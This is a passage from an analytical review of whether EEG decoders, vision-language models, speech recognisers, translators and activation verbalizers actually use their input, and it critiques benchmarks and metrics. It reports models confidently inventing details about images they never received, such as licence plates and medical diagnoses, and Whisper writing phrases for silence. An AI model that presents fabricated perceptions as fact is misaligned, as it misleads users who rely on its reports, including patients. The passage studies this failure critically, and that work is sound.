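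Wang and colleagues attribute GLIM's high score mainly to its stock openings. To test this, they removed phrases such as "The movie" and "He was" from the outputs and references, without using paraphrases. GLIM's BLEU-1 fell from 7.84 to 6.10 and its BLEU-2 from 1.28 to 0.78. The openings therefore account for only about a fifth of the BLEU-1 score. Shorter references probably explain much of the rest of the inflation.

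The paraphrases do seem to help in training. When Wang and colleagues trained SemKey without them, its retrieval accuracy against 23 others fell from 16.2% to 8.7%.

### A better score can't repair a leaking test

Retrieval accuracy can detect a model that writes the same sentence every time, but not teacher forcing. With teacher forcing, Wang and Ji's system had a retrieval accuracy of 95.66% against one other text and 68.48% against 23 others. The second figure is more than four times SemKey's. Even the true sentences score below 100% (99.49% and 89.85%), probably because several people read each one, so a duplicate sometimes appears among the alternatives.

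The film review shows how this can happen. An output that contains "good", "but", "is it" and "one" in the right places will usually be closer to that review than to somebody's biography. Retrieval accuracy measures whether the output contains information about the reference, and under teacher forcing much of that information comes from the reference itself. Wang and colleagues noticed that these outputs often ended in strings of meaningless letters, but the retrieval scores did not reflect this problem.

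### Does SemKey decode faithfully?

When Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on random noise, GLIM still produced sentence-like text about senators and people called Charles. Its content recall fell from 1.24% to 0.56%, so it had not ignored its input completely. SemKey produced jumbled word fragments in several languages. Its retrieval accuracy against 23 other candidates dropped to 11.13% when half of its input was noise and to chance when all of it was. SemKey's output therefore depends on what the encoder supplies, although a model can also break down on noise because noise is unfamiliar.

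Wang and colleagues also altered the four predicted properties in SemKey's prompt. Replacing them with "XXXX" halved retrieval accuracy against 23 others, to 8.21%, and replacing them with their opposites lowered it to 8.16%. They take this as evidence that accurate predictions drive SemKey's results. If that were so, wrong predictions should lower accuracy more than missing ones, but the two results were almost the same. The decoder may work badly with any prompt unlike those it was trained on.

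The claim that SemKey's text is "semantically faithful" needs more evidence than dependence on the input. On the harder retrieval test, SemKey's score was stable over seven training runs and about four times chance, but the model still fails on five out of six recordings.

Content recall is weaker evidence. SemKey recovers about 27 of every 1,000 content words, while a system that always writes the same sentence recovers about 20. This difference is larger than the variation between SemKey's training runs. However, a model that knew only the type of text could gain a few words by writing "movie" in reviews and "American" in biographies, and a constant sentence chosen to maximise recall, which this one was not, might score higher. A recall of 2.71% does not support the claim that SemKey decodes individual words faithfully.

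Some of the printed examples suggest that SemKey captures more than the type of text. Four of the 27 true sentences mention a marriage, and SemKey also wrote about marriage for all four. For "He is married to singer Chynna Phillips", it produced a sentence about a man who married Patricia Arquette in 1953. But the 27 examples are a small part of the 2,227 test recordings, and SemKey also mentioned a marriage for a sentence about an animated television show. Wang and colleagues call SemKey's absolute performance relatively low and say that it falls short of practical use.

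## Do vision-language models answer without looking at the image?

Scalp recordings may contain too little information about language for any model to decode, so a model may lose nothing by ignoring them. Vision-language models, which connect a pretrained language model to an image encoder, have much more to gain from their input: a photograph of a bus, for example, plainly shows its colour. Yet they also answer questions about images they have not received, and many of these answers are correct.

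### Language priors in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it. People wrote the questions for one widely used dataset while looking at the images, so they mostly asked about things in them. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that always answering "yes" to questions that start with "Do you see a" scores 87%. They asked workers to find a second, similar image that gave the same question a different answer. VQA v2 contains both images, so a model that ignores them gets at least one answer wrong. The workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, including one that required a non-yellow banana.

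In VQA v2, the same answers are common in training and testing. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data so that the common answers differ between the two. The accuracy of SAN, a popular model at the time, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%. A model that received only the question fell from 43.0% to 16.0%, so SAN's lead over it stayed at 9.0 points. SAN clearly relied on common answers, but it seems to have gained as much from the images as before. A model that sensibly falls back on common answers when an image is unclear would also lose accuracy on this test.

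### Answers about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked newer models about images without supplying any. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, some at several reasoning settings. A reply counts as a *mirage* if the model answers as though it had an image and expresses no doubt. GPT-5 judged the replies.

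Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

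The mirage rate depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models reported the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than when a program called them directly, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this advantage. Some of these mirages therefore result from a model accepting the user's false statement that something was attached. They are still a practical danger, because software could send the same line after a failed upload.

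Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diseases together outnumbered both. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt may explain part of this, because it referred to "my" scan and asked for a final diagnosis. People who write that are probably more likely than average to be ill, so it may be reasonable to favour disease somewhat. Other models may not favour disease. For a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report that found nothing wrong.

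### Later models

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. They paired each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, so the rate can't exceed 75%, because a quarter of the inputs have the correct image. The table converts their figures to shares of the inputs with a black or wrong image. In the second condition, the model also had to state whether the image was related to the question, unrelated or blank.

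| Model | Answered without expressing doubt | Accepted the image when asked to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 10% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | almost 100% | 100% |

The rates in the first column are probably too high, because the judge, GPT-4o mini, checked only whether the reply expressed uncertainty. A model that correctly described the wrong image could therefore count as producing a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues had people check a sample of replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to black and wrong images, and estimated a mirage rate of 39.4%, compared with 74.1% from a similar text-only judge.

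The second column is evidence that the stronger models do use the images. Claude Opus 4.8 classified 87.8% of inputs correctly, so it can't have achieved its low acceptance rate just by rejecting everything. To detect that a real photograph doesn't fit a question, a model has to use information from both. Most of these models could detect a mismatch when prompted to check for one, but without that prompt they usually answered anyway.

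### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was towards the top of that range on the medical ones.

These percentages include what a model would score by guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans would keep about 71% of that accuracy without them by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, which asks about microscope images, GPT-5.1 also kept 71% of its accuracy, scoring 61.5% with images and 43.8% without. If every question has five options, guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 would then have kept only 57% of its accuracy above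 that level, which is still far more than guessing would explain.

Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy gained by adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. It scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and it scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA and gained 39.9 points. Either these counts come from a separate run or the statement is too strong.

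Ahmed and colleagues' comparison covers some later models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as well as Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Average accuracy on MicroVQA was 57% without images and 60% with them. On DocVQA, it was 12% and 89%. The models acknowledged the missing image in 43% of their DocVQA replies but almost never on MicroVQA. (GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so its contribution to these averages is unreliable.)

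### Removing the image silently or telling the model to guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 either the usual prompt, which still referred to an image, or a version that added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason.

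GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess than with silent removal. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. If the instruction made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes there is an image. As evidence that hidden patterns play a role, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. But the instruction to guess could also lower accuracy in simpler ways, for instance by making the model reason less or decline to answer more often. This test covered only one model, so others might respond differently.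 Whatever the cause, benchmark developers who tell a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text.

### The text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and answers. On a held-out test set, the model outscored every large vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays it had never received.

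The original model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its training data is unlikely to include the test questions. But the model had also been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the radiologists had no such practice. It could have learned which answers are common for each type of question and how the wording of the correct option tends to differ from the others, which would not help with a patient.

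This model is a prior-only baseline, and its результат shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require reading X-rays. Other models may get their scores differently, since they may never have learned the benchmark's patterns. The five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 61% on ReXVQA without the X-rays and 74% with them. Training a vision-language model of similar size on the same 100,000 questions, once with the X-rays and once without, would show how much the images add after a model has learned the patterns.

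### Radiology reports

When a model writes a whole report on an X-ray instead of choosing an option, it is harder to detect that the model ignored the image. Even an abnormal chest X-ray usually shows many normal structures, so much of the report consists of routine sentences. GPT-5's report on the missing X-ray would have been a good report for many real patients. It used the standard headings and described a normal heart and clear lungs with no fluid around them.

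A constructed example shows how word overlap can reward such a text. Suppose a radiologist wrote: "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Fracture of the left sixth rib." These are the scores of two possible outputs:

| Output | Matching words | BLEU-1 | Reports the fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. | 17 of 17 | 70 | no |
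| Left sixth rib fracture. Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. No consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax. | 9 of 14 | 34 | yes |

The first output could be the same for every patient, yet it scores twice as high as the one that found the injury. This example shows that a report can score well without using the X-ray, but it doesn't show how often report generators ignore X-rays. To test a generator, researchers can score one fixed normal report against the same references and separately count how many abnormal findings the generator detects. If the generator scores no better than the fixed report and misses most abnormalities, its text is of little use, even if it is fluent.

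Checking whether a model detects a wrong X-ray is less informative, because a question like "Is there a pleural effusion?" makes sense for any chest X-ray and so leaves no mismatch to detect. Miah and colleagues built a detector that compares image features with the question, and on ReXVQA it did no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another patient's. A report generator, like a captioner, should describe whichever image it receives.

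### Does the model use the images it receives?

A high score without images shows that a model can answer many of a benchmark's questions from their text, but not that it ignores an image when it has one. Asked the color of a yellow banana or a red bus, a model would give the same answer whether it used the image or relied on the usual color. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and state that they don't claim models never use images.

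They propose a procedure called B-Clean to make benchmarks more informative:

1. Run every model under comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions it can answer too.
4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

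Asadi and colleagues applied this to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without the optional step. It removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. With images, the models then scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
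| MedXpertQA | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that these models use images. All three had failed every remaining question without the image, but answered at least two thirds correctly with it. Some of that could be luck, because the models choose their words partly at random and might get a few questions right on a second attempt without images, but they would be very unlikely to get two thirds right that way.

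On MicroVQA, the models scored about as well as guessing, and GPT-5.1 scored somewhat worse. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero on the cleaned benchmark, because the procedure removes every question it answered correctly without them. GPT-5.1's low score therefore suggests that it often kept to a wrong answer based on the text. It may have partly neglected the microscope images, or it may have tried to read them, failed, and fallen back on the text.

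B-Clean also removes questions that a model got right by luck, so a removed question can't necessarily be answered from text. Three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate 58% of the questions. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to their five models, it flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would have flagged 69.9%. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions that aren't yes/no, and the rule flagged 17.5% of those.

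Asadi and colleagues point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, finishing only 2.0 and 1.1 points apart. With about 500 questions left, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### Can internal activations reveal a mirage?

A model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes, might show whether it used the image even when its answer doesn't. Researchers check this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations. Miah and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tell matching images from wrong but real ones. It ranked a matching pair above a mismatched pair about 90% of the time. As with the instructions in the robot models, the information reached the model's layers, but the model usually answered without mentioning the mismatch.

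In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe can identify a mirage in a harder case, when the model has the right image. Nobody can directly observe whether such a reply is a mirage, so they inferred it by comparing the model's replies to each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the reply without the image said that something was missing.

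They then had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times. Sometimes the label changed between phrasings, although the image and the meaning stayed the same. They collected these cases into pairs so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic. They ran the experiment on Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

Probes trained on these pairs predicted the label with 72.2% accuracy for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 64.9% and 52.2%, so the activations seem to carry a little information that the wording doesn't. Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image and reached 91.8% and 77.4%. These higher figures are less impressive than they look because the label depends on whether the model's reply mentioned that the image was missing, and this probe also received activations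 from the run that produced that reply.

The labels also may not reliably measure whether the model ignores the image. If the image shows what the model would have assumed anyway, a response can be labeled mirage-like even when the model used the image properly. When only the phrasing of the question changes, the model may use the image the same way both times and differ only in how it responds when the image is missing. The probe could then be detecting phrasings that lead the model to reply that it has no image. The word-based classifier doesn't rule this out, because it was trained on the replies, not the questions.

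Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text offers little help. For Ovis, the correct answer was less probable on average after a VQA-RAD question than after a bare "What is the answer?", but more probable after questions from MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. However, the probes did not improve when the researchers separated the questions that a person could answer without the image from those that a person could not.

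They present the distinction between the two kinds as a hypothesis, and their results don't show that a false image exists inside the model. To test for one, researchers could alter the activations that supposedly represent it and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If the model represents a red bus that isn't there, changing the bus's colour to green in that representation should make the model answer "green".

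## Do translation and speech recognition systems write text their source does not contain?

Translation and speech recognition systems generally learn to use their input because the source determines nearly every word of a correct output, whereas a radiology report can be mostly right even if its author never saw the X-ray. These systems can still stop following the source on particular inputs, or partway through a sentence, and keep producing fluent text.

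### Inventions after accurate transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, on 13,140 short recordings of interviews. Some of the interviewees had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For 187 recordings (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, usually after an accurate transcript. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", followed by "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." On a second run it wrote the same opening but continued with a different recipe.

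Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful because the inventions included violence, made-up names or illnesses, or false authority such as a web address or thanks to viewers. They looked for inventions by comparing two runs, so they missed any that came out the same both times. They probably undercounted stock phrases, which are the most likely to recur word for word.

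The researchers suspected that pauses caused the invented text. Recordings of people with aphasia had no voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% in the control group, and their transcripts contained invented text slightly more often (1.7% against 1.2%). In the regression, raising the share of a recording without voice from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.3. Ten extra words multiply the odds by about 1.75, so pauses can't be the whole cause.

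By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Five other companies' services invented none on the same recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and the other services might have failed on other recordings.

### Subtitles for silence

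Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, removed speech from the problem entirely. They gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 clips of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. It wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. These were some of the common outputs:

| Output | Share of all invented outputs |
|---|---|
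| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| meow | 0.48% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% |

Barański and colleagues trace such phrases to training on video transcripts. Subtitle files often contain text that nobody speaks, such as a credit to the subtitler or a thank-you over the closing music. If a developer trains a recogniser on those files, some clips of music or silence have these phrases as labels, and the recogniser lowers its training loss by learning to produce the phrases for such clips.

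On this explanation, the outputs look more like $p(y \mid \text{no speech})$, learned from data in which silence rarely had the correct label, an empty text. The phrases wouldn't come from the label prior $p(y)$, since "Thanks for watching" can hardly make up a tenth of everything people say in videos. The recogniser would therefore be using its input, but it would have learned to associate silence with the wrong text.

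Other results also show that the sound still had some influence on what Whisper wrote. The output "meow" presumably came from recordings of cats. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the clips, Whisper wrote text for 11.6% of the 10-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second ones, and the wording usually changed too.

### Recognisers in 2026

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 still wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three rates are 100%. Such choices about what to count make published rates hard to compare, even for the same model.

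Speech recognisers from developers other than OpenAI also write text their source does not contain. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not OpenAI's Whisper model, tested recognisers on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system.

General audio-language models can also report speech that a recording does not contain. *HalluAudio* (2026) shows how eleven models answered when asked what the speaker says in a clip of white noise. MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." The paper marks only Step-Audio-2-Mini as correct, for reporting white noise, though Pengi's "static" also seems right. The question implied that someone was speaking, just as the questions about missing images implied that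 there was an image.

Developers can add non-speech clips with empty labels to the training data, but the recogniser may then write less overall without learning to tell speech from other sounds. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained this way. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41.1% of stock phrases when they were spoken, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58.0% of clips of repeated speech.

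Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, so that the training data included examples where the model should transcribe "thanks for watching" as well as examples where it should not invent the phrase. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these recordings, adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best version wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

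The output of Whisper's encoder seems to contain much of the information the decoder would need to avoid hallucinating. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear classifier could detect hallucinations from the encoder's activations. By shifting those activations, they cut large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports reducing hallucinations by over 80% by adjusting particular attention heads, with no loss of accuracy.

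### Detached translations

In translation, a *detached hallucination* is a fluent output unrelated to the source. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, called such translations "completely untethered from the source material" and developed a way to provoke them by slightly altering the source. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example from a model they had trained on deliberately corrupted data. Given a German source stating that something can be detected only through rigorous checks, the model produced a translation beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

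Raunak and colleagues tested whether translation models hallucinate more on sentences they have memorised. They trained ten German–English models on different subsets of the same data and measured memorisation by how much better models translated a sentence if they had trained on it than if they had not. They then added a common word to the start of the source and counted a hallucination if a previously acceptable translation changed almost completely. This happened to 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences and 1 of 100 others. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they measured memorisation using only exact matches with the reference translation.

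These models were sensitive to their source, since one extra word changed the whole translation. Perhaps they had memorised the source and used it to look up its translation, and the extra word made the lookup fail.

In another experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 ordinary ones. They varied whether the wrong pairs repeated the same 21 sources, the same 21 targets, both or neither, and tested each German–English model on 21 sentences:

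| Mismatched pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | BLEU on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
| Different sources, different targets | 7 hallucinations, none copied | 33.75 |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 copied from training | 33.26 |
| Repeated sources, different targets | 16 outputs that repeat phrases over and over | 34.03 |
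| Repeated sources, repeated targets | The wrong targets, as trained | 33.89 |

Repeated targets most closely match the subtitle problem, where one phrase appears with thousands of unrelated sounds. The model reproduced those targets for sentences it had never trained on. In the opposite direction, English to German, it did so for only 2 of the 21, so the size of the effect is uncertain. BLEU scores barely changed in any condition because the ordinary test set rarely triggered the fault.

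Even models trained on clean data can write text unrelated to the source when the subject changes. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical text. Human judges found hallucinations in 1% to 2% of translations of other medical text, but in 33% to 35% of translations of text from computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. One model translated a line from the Koran that warns against listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines," which keeps the "not" but otherwise uses the language of medicine leaflets.

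Wang and Sennrich then compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations of unfamiliar sources and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the model was unlikely to recover from a wrong start. They attribute this partly to training with correct prefixes. Further training on the model's own translations reduced the two hallucination rates to 29% and 26%.

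The encoder can also be at fault. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that hallucinations often accompany poor encoder representations, especially of individual words, and that the decoder's attention to the encoder sometimes corrects the encoder's errors.

Language models that translate tend to fail differently. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) quotes earlier research in which these models' hallucinations were mostly text in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. The extra text may be only partly detached from the source, which makes it harder to detect.

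Translation systems still produce text fully detached from the source in languages with little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English from languages such as Dinka and Kanuri, and often found that a model had hallucinated an entire set of medical conversations. Some outputs were built around one key word from the source, and many had religious themes. Bible translations make up much of the parallel text in many such languages, which would explain the themes, though the researchers did not test this.

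It is hard to say how common the problem is overall because studies count different errors. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), people found hallucinated or inconsistent content in roughly 13% to 17% of translations between Bangla and Sylheti by five language models, but that definition is much broader than detachment. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) also counts untranslated words and needless repetition, and *Fact over Fiction* (2026) classes a fluent translation with a wrong number as "strongly detached".

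### Splitting a prediction between source and prefix

If a translator drifts away from its source, its later words should depend more on the *prefix*, the words it has already written. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the most probable next token and passes that score backwards through the network. Each neuron $j$ divides its share, $R_j$, among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what they added to its value. Leaving out constant terms, the rule is

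$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. Suppose a neuron holds 0.6 of the score and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. They receive 0.45, 0.15 and 0. Attention layers need an approximation, but they obey the same accounting.

At each decoder layer, part of the score passes to the encoder and eventually reaches the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix. No step creates or loses any of the score, so after division by the total,

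$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1.$$

Voita and colleagues applied this to English–French models and found that the source's share fell as a translation went on. When they replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated French sentence, the share dropped sharply at every position, even after a single wrong token. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million pairs, generally relied more on the source. During training, the source's share fell, then rose, then settled, as one would expect if a model learns what the target language looks like before it learns to translate.

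Those random prefixes simulate hallucinations, but the model did not write them. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) makes this objection and repeats the analysis on hallucinations that models produced.

Voita and colleagues had reported averages, whereas *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) explains single predictions. Its method, ALTI+, builds on attention rollout, which treats the network as a graph and follows information along its paths instead of passing a score backwards. ALTI+ measures how close each input's contribution comes to a layer's output vector, turns these distances into shares, and multiplies the shares along every path. When Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown token into the prefix, the source's share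 fell. It was also lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) measures the influence of the source and prefix more directly, by adding noise to one or the other and recording how much the probability of the next token varies.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) found that treating a low source share as a sign of hallucination doubled the accuracy of detecting the most severe cases. Comparing the meanings of source and translation with a separate multilingual model worked even better.

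Attributing a share of a prediction to the source doesn't mean that the source affected it. The first token has no prefix, so the method attributes it entirely to the source by definition, even if the model starts every translation with the same word. Later tokens can have the same problem. If an encoder produced identical vectors for all sources, the method could still attribute part of the score to those vectors, although changing the source would not affect the output.

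A low source share doesn't prove that the model neglected the source either, because the prefix may properly determine the next word. The shares also depend on how contributions are calculated. Voita and colleagues ignored negative contributions because including them gave patterns that looked unreasonable. ALTI+ leaves out the final step that turns scores into probabilities, so it can't explain why one word was more probable than another.

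### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Like the EEG models, these systems produce text typical of their training data when they can't use the input. Wang and Ji's system wrote about political careers, and the medical translator wrote warnings about machinery. But Whisper large-v3 gets only 3.5% of words wrong on clear English speech, which would be impossible if it ignored the recording. The text it produces from noise is therefore not evidence that it ignores speech. The decisive evidence against the EEG models was that they did no better with real recordings than with noise.

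Local failures can be almost absent from ordinary test data. Using an automatic search, Zolkepli found hallucinations in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and videos cut to the parts with speech. The rate was 54.70% in AudioSet, which also comes from online video but is not cut this way.

A silent recording is strong evidence that nobody spoke, so the right transcript is empty. The photograph of the bus at dusk, by contrast, gives little evidence of the bus's colour. Dinka text is closer to that photograph for a model that can barely read Dinka, because the model gets little evidence of what the translation should be. Fluent English on a likely subject may then be the best guess as measured by the training loss, though a patient would be better off with no translation.

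## Do models that describe another model's activations read those activations?

An *activation verbalizer* is a conditional text generator that takes activations from another language model, the *target*, and describes in words what they represent. Nobody can read the activations, so nobody can compare the description with its source the way a bilingual reader can compare a translation with the original. The verbalizer is also a pretrained language model, often a copy of the target, so it has learned enough to write a plausible description without using the activations.

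### From activations to words

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two early methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* One of them, Patchscopes, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. A researcher runs the target on a text about, say, the United States and copies one token's activation at one layer. The researcher then runs the verbalizer on a prompt that asks for the country's currency, replaces one of the verbalizer's activations with the copied one, and lets it continue writing.

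Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the target's activations. It takes the activations of every token in the text from one layer of the target, inserts them into the verbalizer's first layer, and adds a question. The training set, LatentQA, comes from conversations in which the target was told, for example, to act like a pirate, so the right answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" is known from the instruction.

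Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes/no questions about texts, as well as a task in which the verbalizer predicts the words that came before or after the activations. The verbalizer's prompt has one placeholder token for each activation $v$. After the second layer, the method adds $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

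$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

A *natural language autoencoder* works without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of one activation $h$, and a *reconstructor*, $R$, tries to compute the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error,

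$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* tests a description of an activation by reconstructing the activation from it, because nobody knows what an activation encodes and so nobody can check the description directly. One copy of the model writes the description, and another reconstructs the activation. Both copies are first trained on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that produced the activation. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%.

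### Why safety researchers want them

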